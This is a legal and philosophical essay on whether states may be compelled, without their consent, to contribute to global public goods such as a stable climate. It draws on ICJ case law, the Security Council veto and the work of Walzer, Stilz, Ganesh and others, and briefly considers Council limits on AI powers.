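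The evidence on whether states obeyed is mixed, and terrorist attacks continued. By early 2005, states had reportedly frozen $147 million belonging to people and groups linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, though that figure may be inflated. The number of parties to the financing treaty rose from 4 to 156 by April 2007. A committee that the Council set up to monitor compliance relied on technical help, publicity and persuasion, and had never asked for sanctions against anyone when Helfer wrote.

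### The veto

Except on procedural questions, a Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is voting on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself. Other states can't abolish the veto on their own, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

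The Council therefore can't compel the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, to accept limits on AI. It could compel most other countries if both agreed or abstained.

The two could also use the Council to bind themselves. A resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 would apply to every state, including them. If it had no end date, neither could repeal it alone, because the other could veto the repeal. But if one of them broke the rules, it could veto any Council resolution to punish it.

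### Economic pressure and the Nicaragua judgment

States can also pressure one another directly. The leading judgment on how far they may go is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports. The Court held that pressure is unlawful intervention if it is coercive and concerns something the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system, economic system or foreign policy. Force is the most obvious form of coercion, and the Court held that supporting the contras was also unlawful intervention.

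Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and, in 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. The Court held, with almost no explanation, that these measures did not breach the customary rule against intervention. A state doesn't have to keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. But the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce the two countries had signed in 1956.

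In practice, whether economic pressure is legal depends largely on what other states have promised the target. In the earlier example of a country buying reactor fuel from a group of neighbours, the group may stop the sales unless a treaty guarantees them. This test resembles Wertheimer's moral baseline, with treaty rights in place of moral ones. The Court ruled only on the measures before it, so the judgment doesn't establish that all economic pressure is lawful.

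Guzman quotes the judgment as saying that international law has no rules except those that the states concerned accept. The full sentence is only about rules on a state's level of armaments. It therefore supports a general consent rule less strongly than his quotation suggests, but it bears more directly on any technology that governments regard as a weapon.

The United States rejected the judgment, and when Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States protected itself by vetoing the resolution.

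### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The Court's first element doesn't cover everything that happens in a state's territory, because a state isn't entitled to decide freely on all of it. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms and forests in Washington State. It reasoned that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. The ICJ later recognised a wider duty to prevent significant environmental harm as part of customary law.

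In July 2025, the ICJ applied that duty to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. It found that every state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate. The standard is due diligence, which is stringent but takes account of each country's capabilities. A state breaches it by failing to take appropriate measures, and the occurrence of harm is not enough to establish a breach.

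The Court also found a customary duty to cooperate. It requires states to make sustained, good-faith efforts towards collective action, but not to join any particular treaty. States have some choice of means, but they can't present their efforts as purely voluntary contributions exempt from scrutiny. A state outside the climate treaties may satisfy its customary duties by cooperating with their members much as a member would. If it doesn't cooperate in this way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with those duties.

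A state may refuse to join the climate treaty, but it still has to do something about its emissions, so contributions are not entirely voluntary as a matter of law. How much it must do is far less clear, because the opinion doesn't set a figure for any country. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the customary rules they identify are.

The Court also can't hear a case between two states unless both have accepted its jurisdiction. Guzman reports that only a minority of UN members have accepted it in general terms, and that the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council to have done so. States that accept it can add exceptions. Two days before passing a law that allowed it to board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters, Canada excluded disputes over such fisheries measures from the Court's jurisdiction. So a state may have a duty it never agreed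 to, while no court can rule on whether the state has broken it.

The opinion concerned greenhouse gases, whose harm is well documented. Applying its reasoning to an AI system would require evidence that significant harm abroad was foreseeable and that the state could have done something about it.

### Whether the law should depend less on consent

Guzman thinks international law requires too much consent. Defenders of the consent requirement say that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. He answers that a rule such as the ban on war crimes can do good even if states often break it, and that consent doesn't guarantee obedience. Compliance with the WTO's intellectual property agreement, for example, has been a major problem even though every member accepted it. He also doesn't think legitimacy requires unanimity, since most people would call it undemocratic if a small group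 could block any domestic law.

Guzman's main argument is about welfare. If every state has to agree, a new rule must leave none of them worse off. Economists call such a rule a Pareto improvement if at least one state gains. Guzman would also allow some Kaldor-Hicks improvements, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. In the ten-state example, forcing the reluctant tenth state to contribute without compensating it is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto one. Guzman recognises that compensating it makes everyone better off, but bargaining over such payments gets harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement. By 2012, the WTO had 153 members, and the talks it had begun in 2001 showed no sign of agreement.

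One gap in the argument is that a series of Kaldor-Hicks improvements could keep making the same countries poorer even as total wealth rose. Domestic majorities can also repeatedly impose losses on the same people, but those people can usually fall back on courts, elections and welfare payments. Guzman opposes giving international bodies unlimited authority. He proposes only that international organisations issue more recommendations without waiting for unanimous approval, and that governments press one another to follow them. This would probably not sway a state that saves billions by free riding.

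Helfer focuses on when rules made without consent would work. Such rules solve what he calls the "participation deficit", the absence of states that a treaty needs. But they may worsen the "compliance deficit", because a state that would have stayed out can disobey instead. Whether they do depends on the problem. He models terrorist financing partly as a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as all the others do. One country that lets terrorists bank freely can spoil everyone else's effort, so a rule that binds all states gives each a reason to act. He treats airport security as a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least secure airport. But climate change is a prisoner's dilemma, and a duty that a state never accepted doesn't remove its reason to free-ride.

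Law made without consent therefore works best where states need the least coercion. Even there, governments can't be sure that others will carry out their legal duties, and Helfer accepts that countries facing little risk from terrorism will spend little on preventing it. He expects conditional aid and pressure from powerful states to provide part of the incentive. Environmental treaties show how reluctant governments are to impose stricter limits on states that object. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten some existing limits over a member's objection, but when Helfer wrote, they had never done so.

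Meyer agrees with Guzman and Helfer that each state's individual consent matters less than it used to, though he notes that international organisations still rarely have the power to formally bind dissenting states. The larger change, he argues, is that states now negotiate in standing bodies that must approve a text together before any of them can ratify it. Requiring joint approval can strengthen holdouts. When members of the International Criminal Court negotiated amendments on the crime of aggression in 2010, the text needed consensus, so states that probably never meant to ratify it were able to weaken it.

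Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, responds to Nico Krisch's study of state practice, which found states turning from treaties to informal forums and unilateral action. Ginsburg agrees about the direction but calls the shift incomplete. He also questions the distinction between climate change and weakest-link goods. Even if the United States and China both cut their emissions, a few refusals could undo much of the effort through leakage, as emissions move to the states that refuse. On that view, the law depends on consent in an area where holdouts do damage beyond their own emissions.

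### The member in breach, the withdrawing state and the outsider

International law gives states the most options when a treaty member breaks its obligations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, as published by the FCDO, the other parties can respond to a serious breach by unanimously agreeing to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all parties. This remedy is awkward for a public good such as a stable climate, because the other parties can't exclude the offender from it. If they all stop cutting emissions, they also hurt themselves, so threatening to do so had little credibility in the economic models. Article 60 doesn't prevent a treaty from setting its own penalties, such as trade restrictions. Under the general law of state responsibility, an injured state may also suspend other obligations it owes the offender, as long as its response is proportionate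 and doesn't involve force.

A withdrawing state has to follow the treaty's exit clause. If there isn't one, it can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the other parties consent. In the first two cases it must give at least twelve months' notice. After leaving, the state remains responsible for earlier breaches. Under Article 43, it also keeps any duty it would have had without the treaty. For example, a state that leaves the climate treaties is still obliged to prevent significant harm to the climate.

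A state that has not joined a treaty owes nothing under it, but custom, peremptory norms and Security Council decisions still apply to that state. Other states may cut aid to it, refuse it technology or withhold new trade deals, unless they have promised otherwise. Tariffs are harder to justify if both sides belong to the WTO, whose members may not discriminate against one another's goods unless an exception applies. Nordhaus therefore assumed that his climate club would change trade law before imposing tariffs. Military force is unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence or with the consent of the state where it is used.

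These rules would let a rich country cut off aid to a poor one for refusing a treaty that would leave it worse off, even if the rich country had caused most of the problem. They might also forbid a tariff that would prevent a disaster, because the tariff would break a promise in an old trade agreement. The Security Council could lawfully impose sanctions on a small country for conduct that it could never punish in the United States or China. Whether any of this is justified is a moral question about what states owe one another.

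## The moral argument that supply must be voluntary

People who say that sovereign states must contribute voluntarily seldom set out their moral reasoning in full. It comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. States hold supreme authority within their own territory.
2. If a state holds supreme authority, no one may impose duties on it without its consent.
3. Making a state contribute to a global public good imposes a duty on it without its consent.
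4. So no one may make states contribute, and the supply of global public goods must be voluntary.

The second premise uses "may" in a moral sense, but the first premise sounds like a description. If the first premise describes who actually holds power, it proves little, because warlords control territory too and nobody infers that outsiders must leave them alone. If it describes the law, it doesn't support a claim as broad as the second premise, because customary law and Security Council decisions already bind states that never agreed to them. The law also can't settle whether states ought to change it. The argument works only if "supreme authority" means a moral right not to be bound without consent. But then the first premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove, and its defenders still have to explain where that right comes from.

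The third premise has a gap as well. A tax imposes a duty, but a tariff on a country outside Nordhaus's climate club leaves that country free to stay out and pay the tariff. Defenders of the argument could widen the second premise to forbid penalties as well as duties. That would bring back the dispute about baselines, because whether a loss of trade is a penalty depends on what other countries owed the country facing the tariff.

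Even a sound version of the argument would show only that others may not force a state to contribute, not that the state does nothing wrong by free-riding. Similarly, a man can have a duty to visit his dying father even if nobody may force him to go.

### Consent

The most direct defence of this right's absence is that authority is legitimate only if those under it have agreed to it. John Locke argued this about governments, and the standard objection is that hardly any citizen has ever been asked. It is easier to ask states, because there are only about 200 of them and they have officials and procedures for accepting treaties. Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, draws on Locke to argue that actual consent is both possible and appropriate for much of international law, because cooperation between states differs from cooperation within them.

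This view also holds that benefiting someone isn't enough to justify compelling them. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich, 2014) examines from a Lockean perspective why people's interest in having a state doesn't give it the right to govern them. If a builder mends your roof while you are away and then sends a bill, you may be better off and still owe him nothing. In the ten-state example, penalties left every state better off, but that alone wouldn't entitle nine of them to penalise the tenth.

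However, a person's consent matters because she is committing her own life, whereas a government commits millions of other people. A dictator's signature or refusal reveals little about what those people would accept. Lister also thinks states may enforce peremptory norms, narrowly understood, against a state that never agreed to them, so he doesn't treat consent as the only source of legitimacy. If some duties bind without consent, someone who relies on consent has to explain why a duty not to flood one's neighbours isn't one of them. Lister acknowledges that lawyers and philosophers dispute whether consent is foundational, and that perhaps only a minority of them think it is.

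John Rawls included consent in his principles for relations between peoples, one of which is that peoples "are parties to the agreements that bind them" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *International Distributive Justice*, 2013). This principle would stop a treaty from binding an outsider, but it doesn't settle whether the treaty's members may stop trading with that outsider.

### Self-determination

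Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, answered four critics who said that his theory of just war protected tyrants. He replied that the political community, rather than its government, deserves protection. The community's members have a right to live under institutions they have worked out among themselves, often over generations. Foreigners know too little about that history to judge those institutions, so they must presume a certain "fit" between a people and its government unless the lack of it is radically apparent.

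He illustrates this with the revolution in Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. In between, they negotiated with other groups to broaden their support and had to commit to the kind of regime they would create. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut that bargaining short and helped decide what replaced the dictatorship.

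Walzer objects to imposing a new regime on another country even without violence. He imagines that Sweden has a chemical which, added to Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats and leave them with no sense of loss. He assumes the new regime would be far better than the religious dictatorship it replaced, but is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

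But a carbon price, unlike the chemical in Walzer's example, leaves Algerians with their religion, constitution and rulers. Walzer forbids outsiders to determine a country's domestic constitution, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to exclude every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, though drawing the line would be difficult. Even his presumption against military intervention gives way in cases such as massacre, enslavement and wars of national liberation. Self-determination can also count in favour of compulsion, because the people of a low-lying island can't go on working out their institutions if other countries' emissions submerge it.

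Wiens (2011) raises a more practical worry in a draft paper, *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments*. He starts from a theory of development in which rulers govern well when they depend on their citizens, for instance for tax revenue, and the citizens can withhold their cooperation. Rulers who have to satisfy outsiders may pay less attention to their own people. Money from abroad has a similar effect, because it lets rulers manage without their citizens' taxes. This counts against both threatening a reluctant government and paying it to contribute. The theory applies less clearly to trade penalties, because a tariff on a country's steel hurts its steelmakers, who then have their own reasons to press their government for a change of policy.

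### Domination of weak states

Small and poor countries have a more pressing reason to insist on consent, because strong countries will do the coercing. *A Leap into Darkness* (Smith, 2013) defines domination as subjection to someone's arbitrary superior power, and calls power arbitrary when its holder is not accountable to the people under it.

Smith imagines a community whose members spend every night in a fortified building. The only door locks automatically, and a man in a sealed office has the button that opens it. In one version, he always presses it. In another, he makes everyone dance for him first, and in a third he makes them exercise because he rightly thinks it will improve their health. Smith holds that the man dominates them in all three versions, since their treatment depends on what he happens to want. They are much freer if they can vote to replace him.

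If a group of rich countries threatens a poor one with tariffs for the sake of the climate, the poor country can object that nobody holds the group to account, even if the group has good intentions and gets good results.

Even if all contributions were voluntary, powerful states could still dominate others. They could cut off aid or close their markets for reasons of their own, and Smith finds domination throughout the existing system of international coercion. The version of the example with the vote suggests making that power accountable instead. The states that might face penalties could help write the rules, and someone other than the enforcers could decide who has broken them. The rules would also have to apply to the strongest states. The Security Council does not meet this requirement because of the veto, and a climate club would not meet it if some members were too big to punish.

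Smith is pessimistic about reform. He considers a Kantian federation, Rawls's society of peoples, a world state and networks of international institutions. In his view, each either leaves domination in place or cannot be achieved without undermining the just relations that members of legitimate states already have. The objection to domination seems the strongest of the moral grounds for requiring consent, but it protects only weak states, since the United States could hardly complain that Fiji was dominating it.

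### Reasonable disagreement

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making. Dissolving the Paradox*, argues that reasonable disagreement among states about what international law should require justifies asking for their consent. This is her answer to the apparent paradox that international law binds states only if they agree to it, even though they disagree about what it should require. If governments can reasonably rank goods differently and no higher authority can judge between them, then compelling one of them means replacing its ranking with another country's.

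Countries' priorities do differ. An article in The Broker notes that a country with low life expectancy may care more about its present health problems than about climate change. Kaul (2022), in *Devising a fitting approach to GPGs*, therefore refuses to define global public goods as goods that benefit everyone. She also points out that powerful countries may have decided which goods are public. For example, the knowledge of how to make a medicine is non-rivalrous, but patents keep much of it private, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government that could not get a vaccine recipe may well question why its emissions are treated as a global concern.

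Still, citizens disagree about public goods too, and governments tax them without getting everyone's consent. Requiring every state's consent also favors polluters, who can keep polluting when talks fail. In the ten-state example, the reluctant tenth state has different interests from the rest, which is a reason to hear it out and perhaps compensate it. But many states that refuse to contribute are ordinary free riders, which agree that the good is worth having but would prefer that others pay for it.

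### Justice without a common sovereign

In *The Problem of global justice*, Nagel (2005) argues that people owe one another socioeconomic justice, the kind that limits inequality, only as members of a shared state. A state forces laws on its citizens while treating them as having jointly made those laws, and this relationship creates demands for equality. No sovereign of this kind governs the whole world, so relations between countries are a matter of bargaining and humanitarian concern. A defender of voluntary supply could argue from this that if states don't owe one another a fair division of costs, a state that declines to pay its share has broken no duty, and the others have nothing to enforce.

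But Nagel's humanitarian duties hold without a common sovereign. They require people to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, and an epidemic or a failed harvest can cause such suffering and threaten those rights. His theory makes it hard to say exactly how much Denmark and Brazil each owe towards a stable climate, but that difficulty doesn't imply that either may let its factories poison people abroad.

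The premise that justice needs a common authority can also support the opposite conclusion, that states' obligations to one another don't depend on their choice. *International and Cosmopolitan Political Obligations* (2021) argues for this conclusion on the grounds that even internally just states can properly respect one another's sovereignty only by establishing a transnational authority. If that is right, the argument from sovereignty can't rule out such an authority, because respecting sovereignty requires one.

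### Kaul's dual-compatibility principle

Kaul defends voluntary supply without claiming that states have a right to free-ride. Under her "dual compatibility principle", states would make two commitments. First, they would design agreements that every party regards as compatible with its sovereignty, meaning that each sees the agreement as the best available way to serve its national interests. Second, they would exercise their sovereignty with respect for other states' interests and for agreed global goals, including whatever a public good needs to work.

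Kaul suggests that an agreement is compatible with sovereignty if states decide for themselves whether to take part, have access to all the official information and clearly benefit overall, though the gains may come over time and across several issues. In return, states would avoid harmful spillovers across borders where they can, pay a fair share of what they have agreed to do together and submit to monitoring. The Broker article calls a similar idea "responsible sovereignty" and compares it to personal freedom, which people have only if they respect the freedom of others.

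She opposes pressure partly because she thinks power politics is losing its effectiveness as governments in the Global South demand more say, and partly out of respect for other countries. In her view, negotiators should not tell others what is good for them, or even offer "carrots" or threaten "sticks". This is in tension with her advice to work out what incentives each country needs to cooperate. Perhaps she objects only to inducements that strong countries devise for weak ones, not to payments that all of them agree on.

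If a state accepts both commitments and ignores the second, Kaul offers little beyond monitoring that would expose it. The experiments by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm give her only limited support, because the rules that worked well there required every player to negotiate, and Kaul would let states decline to negotiate.

### Does sovereignty cover only internal affairs?

The definition of sovereignty suggests a reply to the whole argument. A state has supreme authority within its territory, and smoke that drifts across the border has left that territory. On this reply, the second premise is true only of internal affairs, so a state that harms its neighbours can't appeal to sovereignty when they act to stop it. *Global and Local Sovereignties* (Shebaya, 2009) includes subject matter in the definition of sovereignty, alongside supremacy, authority and territory. Shebaya would keep state sovereignty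 but add narrowly limited global sovereignties. An authority over emissions alone, for example, would be far from a world state.

But most policies have effects abroad. When the United States raises interest rates, governments that have borrowed in dollars may have to pay more. A rich country that trains too few nurses recruits them from poorer countries. If any effect on foreigners meant that a policy was no longer an internal affair, states would have almost no internal affairs.

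Charles Beitz, one of Walzer's four critics, similarly argued that states were no longer relatively self-enclosed. Walzer answered that a country's own politics still shape its people's lives more than any foreign decision short of an invasion. He cited Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran as evidence that even economically dependent states can change course.

So the reply needs a narrower test. A bakery does not wrong the shop next door by selling better bread and taking its customers, but it does by filling that shop with smoke. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required serious injury, and the article in The Broker limits a state's responsibility to undue harm that the state could reasonably be expected to prevent. A test with these conditions would cover a factory that poisons a shared river and a government that hides an epidemic, but not most school, tax and labour policy. Some cases would remain disputed.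 For instance, higher American interest rates could push a poor country into default, which might do more damage than many polluters do.

The narrower test also applies to fewer free riders, because it covers states that do harm but not states that merely fail to help. A country that had vaccinated its own people and gave nothing to the smallpox campaign harmed no one. A small country's emissions do almost no harm by themselves, so it is also exempt unless the test counts all countries' emissions together.

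Remedies raise a further difficulty, because stopping the smoke may require a government to close mines or raise fuel taxes, which are clearly internal matters. Outsiders can allow for this by demanding a result, such as a given cut in emissions, and letting the country decide how to achieve it. Inspection leaves less room for this because inspectors have to enter the country. And even if one state has no exclusive authority over a problem, its neighbours don't automatically gain authority over it. Somebody still has to decide who caused the harm and what they must do about it.

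### Agreeing in advance to penalties

Another reply accepts the second premise and denies the third. A state may agree now to penalties that others will impose if it later breaks the rules. They would then be acting with its consent, even if it strongly objects at the time. Similarly, a borrower who pledges her house as security and then stops paying can't call it theft when the bank takes the house.

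The appeal to consent works well against a member in breach if the state had a real choice and knew what it was accepting. It works less well when the consent was very general, as it was when most states joined the United Nations, long before the Security Council legislated against terrorist financing. Consent also weakens with time, since a dictator may sign a treaty and leave a later democracy to face the penalties.

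A withdrawing state agreed to the exit clause as well as the penalties, so punishing it for a lawful exit would break the agreement. Negotiators could make leaving harder by requiring a long notice period or a forfeitable deposit. States that signed would have consented to these terms too, but each term gives governments another reason not to sign. The extreme case is the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's irrevocable alliance, in which princes would have bound their successors forever. If consent matters because a people should control its own affairs, one generation's consent is a poor reason to bind every later generation.

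Outsiders have agreed to nothing, and on Barrett's reasoning they are the states it matters most for penalties to influence. The claim that they would have agreed, at least where everyone does better with penalties than without them, has the same flaw as the builder's argument for sending the bill. Threatening outsiders until they sign doesn't solve the problem either, because a signature produced by a threat can't justify the threat. If the threat was permissible, something other than their consent made it so.

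## The moral case for coercion without a world state

Philosophers have offered several justifications for penalising an outsider that don't depend on its consent. One appeals to fairness towards the states that contribute, another to a duty to help build just institutions, and a third to each state's right to protect its own people's freedom.

Two states from the earlier ten-state example make a good test for them. Each unit of the good costs its supplier 1. Every unit gives the ordinary free rider 0.3 but the reluctant tenth state only 0.05. If all ten states supply one unit each, the free rider therefore gains 2 overall and the reluctant state loses 0.5.

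### Fairness to the states that pay

H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls gave the fairness argument its modern form. If other people contribute to a scheme and you take the benefits, you owe them your share. This clearly applies to the ordinary free rider, which benefits from the other nine states' units and wants the scheme to exist, but relies on the others to do what it refuses to do itself.

Robert Nozick objected that people can't create debts by pressing benefits on one another. Suppose your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and each take a day to entertain the street. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. The usual reply limits the argument to benefits that practically everyone needs, such as physical security, and a stable climate fits that description much better than entertainment does.

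The tenth state is harder to deal with, because the good is worth less to it than what it must contribute. *Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015) discusses the same problem within a country. A public park is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies, and when some people consider a public good harmful, making everyone pay for it begins to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit.

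Fairness may still require the tenth state to bear some of the cost. Suppose the ten states divide the total cost of 10 in proportion to what each gains. The tenth state gets 0.5 of a total benefit of 27.5, so its share of the cost is about 0.18. It could supply its unit and receive 0.82 from the others, for a net gain of 0.32. That is better than the 0 it gets with no agreement but worse than the 0.45 it gets by staying out while the other nine supply. In this case, fairness supports paying the tenth state 0.82 and threatening it with a penalty of about 0.13, which would be enough to bring it in. Without the payment, the penalty would have to be about 0.95.

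In practice, nobody knows exactly what each state gains. Anomaly notes that when a good is global, negotiators find it hard to tell free riders from honest holdouts. Asking people what a public good is worth to them doesn't work well. In one survey he cites, some people would pay more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together.

The fairness argument also applies only if some states are already contributing. Before the scheme starts, a state that stays out isn't taking advantage of anyone, so fairness can justify protecting an existing scheme but not forcing states to set one up.

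### A natural duty to build institutions

A natural duty binds people whether or not they have agreed to anything or received any benefit. On Rawls's account, one such duty is to support just institutions where they exist and to help create them where they don't, if doing so isn't too great a burden. *Global Warming and Our Natural Duties of Justice* (Maltais 2008) applies this duty to the climate. People all over the world are together endangering conditions that everyone depends on, and they can remove the danger only by acting together. Maltais argues that voluntary or weakly enforced treaties won't achieve this, so people have a duty to create a global political authority that can make states comply.

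The third step is a prediction that Maltais made when the Kyoto Protocol was the main climate treaty. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, states choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (Stilz 2024) cites estimates that their pledges would lead to 2.5°C of warming by 2100 and their actual policies to 2.7°C, although the agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. These figures support Maltais's doubts about voluntary treaties, but they don't show that states would obey a stronger authority.

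Maltais thinks the duty follows even from the premises of sceptics such as Nagel, who held that people owe one another socioeconomic justice only within a shared state. In Maltais's view, global warming has extended the scope of justice to the whole world. A follower of Nagel could answer that people who face a common danger still don't share a state.

Even if states have this duty, it doesn't follow that others may enforce it. Stilz draws on Kant to justify enforcement. States that sincerely want to do their part will still disagree about what that part is, such as whether to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, and whether the largest past emitters or the richest countries should do more. Until a common institution settles such questions, nobody's duties are definite enough to act on. A state that rejects every common procedure insists on judging for itself what it owes to others.

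Stilz draws here on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's work on climate change and state consent. On her view, an institution can be legitimate even if a state has refused to consent to it, provided that the refusal was unreasonable. Her example of an unreasonable refusal is George H. W. Bush's statement in 1992 that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". She objects that the statement doesn't even acknowledge the burdens this way of life imposes on others. A poor country may reasonably refuse to give up coal if it has no other way to develop, but its refusal becomes unreasonable once other countries offer help with renewable energy.

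The natural duty therefore depends on what kind of loss a state would suffer, whereas the fairness argument depends on whether the state would lose more than it gains. If the tenth state is an oil exporter that would remain wealthy, it may have no reasonable complaint even though it would lose money. If it is a poor country that would lose its only affordable electricity, it has an excuse that ordinary free riders lack, and it may refuse until the others offer an alternative.

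### When one state acts alone

Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, argues that a state may sometimes make rules for people abroad without waiting for a common institution. Singapore did this in 2014, when it made companies liable for burning forests in Indonesia if the smoke polluted Singapore's air. The European Union did the same when it required all airlines using its airports to offset their emissions, wherever they occurred.

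Ganesh defines freedom as not being subject to another person's will, following the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's interpretation of Kant. Ripstein imagines a community where all the land is private. You can't leave your house without crossing a neighbour's land, so your neighbour decides whether you may see your friends. Even if he always says yes, or you prefer to stay at home, you still need his permission to leave. The state should therefore build public roads and may tax everyone to pay for them. Ganesh similarly defines public goods as things that must be public for everyone to be equally free. This differs from the economic definition used so far, though clean air satisfies both. Without environmental rules, each person's health would depend on polluters' decisions.

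He then extends the argument across borders. A state exists to secure its people's freedom, and some of the goods it needs for this depend on what people do in other countries. If it had to wait for foreign governments to agree, they could stop it from doing its job, and it would be subject to their will like the person without a road. It may therefore regulate the foreign conduct without their consent.

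Ganesh's standard doesn't require proof that the conduct did any damage. If you and your friends play football in the middle of a motorway, you wrong the public even if by luck you delay no one. This makes the standard much easier to meet in climate cases, where tracing a particular flood to a particular factory is close to impossible. It is also more permissive than the *Trail Smelter* ruling, which required serious injury.

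Ganesh sets several limits. The measure must protect the freedom of the state's own people, so a state may not tax another country's citizens to build them an opera house, even if they would enjoy it. It must impose no more than is necessary, which may mean exempting countries that take equivalent steps themselves. The state must let an international court decide whether it has met these two conditions. If it exercises authority over people abroad, it must also respect their human rights.

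On this theory, it makes no difference whether the coerced state benefits from the public good, so the free rider and the tenth state face the same demand. The tenth state can object only that the measure has an improper purpose or goes too far. It could argue that a threat isn't necessary when payment would work, but Ganesh doesn't require compensation.

One of Ganesh's precedents, the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration, is weaker than he suggests. Spain had refused to approve a French hydroelectric project that would not have harmed Spain. The tribunal reasoned that requiring Spain's agreement would have given Spain a veto over France. But the French works were entirely in France, whereas Ganesh wants to justify regulating what people do in other countries.

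Another difficulty is that coercion can fail even when the countries it targets have a duty to cooperate. The EU's highest court upheld the airline rule, but twenty-three countries then threatened to retaliate, and the EU stopped applying it to flights from outside Europe. If Ganesh is right, those countries may have had such a duty.

Stilz, who also starts from Kant, rejects this kind of unilateral rule-making. She argues that a powerful state or group that imposes its own climate rules makes itself the legislator for everyone else and treats other peoples as if their judgment about justice counted for less. Ganesh's court answers part of this objection, because someone other than the enforcer has the last word. But the people who must obey the rules may have had no part in writing them.

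### Confining authority to one subject

A common institution would avoid that problem, provided it didn't take control of everything. Shebaya points out that many states already lack authority over certain subjects. Where church and state are separate, for example, the government doesn't decide religious doctrine. She proposes global institutions that each have final authority over one narrow subject. They would operate in the same territories and check one another. States or smaller communities would keep authority over all other subjects.

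Shebaya's reasons for keeping local authority are mostly practical. People are more likely to take part in politics when they feel connected to the final decision, and a bureaucracy in Belgium would be slow to settle disputes in Myanmar. Local governments can also resist a global institution that abuses its power. Protecting the environment is different, because the prospect that others will free ride may excuse each state from acting at all, which she calls a "sucker exemption". Rules that apply to every state would remove that exemption.

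The philosopher Thomas Pogge, whom Shebaya cites, makes a related proposal to disperse sovereignty vertically among nested territorial units, from the neighbourhood to the world. People would be citizens of all these units at once, and no single level would dominate the others as the state does now.

Either arrangement needs a way to settle where one authority ends and another begins. A limit on emissions, for example, also affects farming, trade and the price of electricity. Shebaya leaves such disputes to bargaining, existing international law and the courts. If one court always had the final say, it would hold some of the supremacy that she wants to divide, although a court without troops would still be far from a world state. She is more hesitant about security, where she thinks the risk of abuse is particularly high, and allows that agreements between states may be better there than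 a single global institution.

### Climate authority and self-determination

Stilz asks whether a climate authority with real powers would violate self-determination, the value Walzer used to argue against outside interference. She thinks self-determination matters because people have an interest in not being ruled by a power that ignores their judgments and values. She voted for John Kerry in 2004 but accepted George W. Bush as president because she shared the country's commitment to its way of choosing presidents. If a foreign army had installed Bush, he and his policies would have been imposed on her.

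Stilz then compares peoples with individuals. A person may choose her own religion and occupation, but she has no right to injure others. Similarly, a people may govern itself, but it has no right to destroy other peoples' basic interests in living where they have built their lives, having a minimally just state and governing themselves. High emissions in industrial countries threaten all three interests for the inhabitants of small island states, so she concludes that those emissions aren't an internal matter.

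This test is narrower than one that counts every effect on foreigners. A people would still decide whether to have a king or a president, and whether to nationalise its mines. An international authority could not take over such choices merely because it would make them more efficiently. The line is not always clear, though. Stilz also lists regulating the economy among the protected choices, and a strict limit on emissions would change an economy that runs on coal.

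She would let an assembly representing the world's peoples make climate law by qualified majority, for instance one that included most peoples in both the Global North and the Global South. She prefers this to a worldwide vote of individuals because a majority might overlook a minority's losses. For example, reflecting sunlight away from the earth could benefit most people by cooling the planet, but it might reduce rainfall and ruin farming in a few countries. Those countries would be far worse off than the tenth state. They could raise their objections in her assembly, but other peoples could still outvote them.

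### Enforcement by exclusion

An assembly of this kind would have no police. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that law can work without them. A community can enforce its law by having its members shut violators out of the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland, one of their examples, had courts but no police. A court could declare a man an outlaw, and it was then up to other Icelanders to treat him as one.

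The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a milder form of the same method. If a member breaks the trade rules and doesn't correct the violation, the WTO can authorise the country that complained to withdraw trade benefits from the violator, for example by raising tariffs. The complaining country's own customs officers collect those tariffs. Each state already controls access to its own market, so enforcement requires no central force and nobody has to enter the violator's territory.

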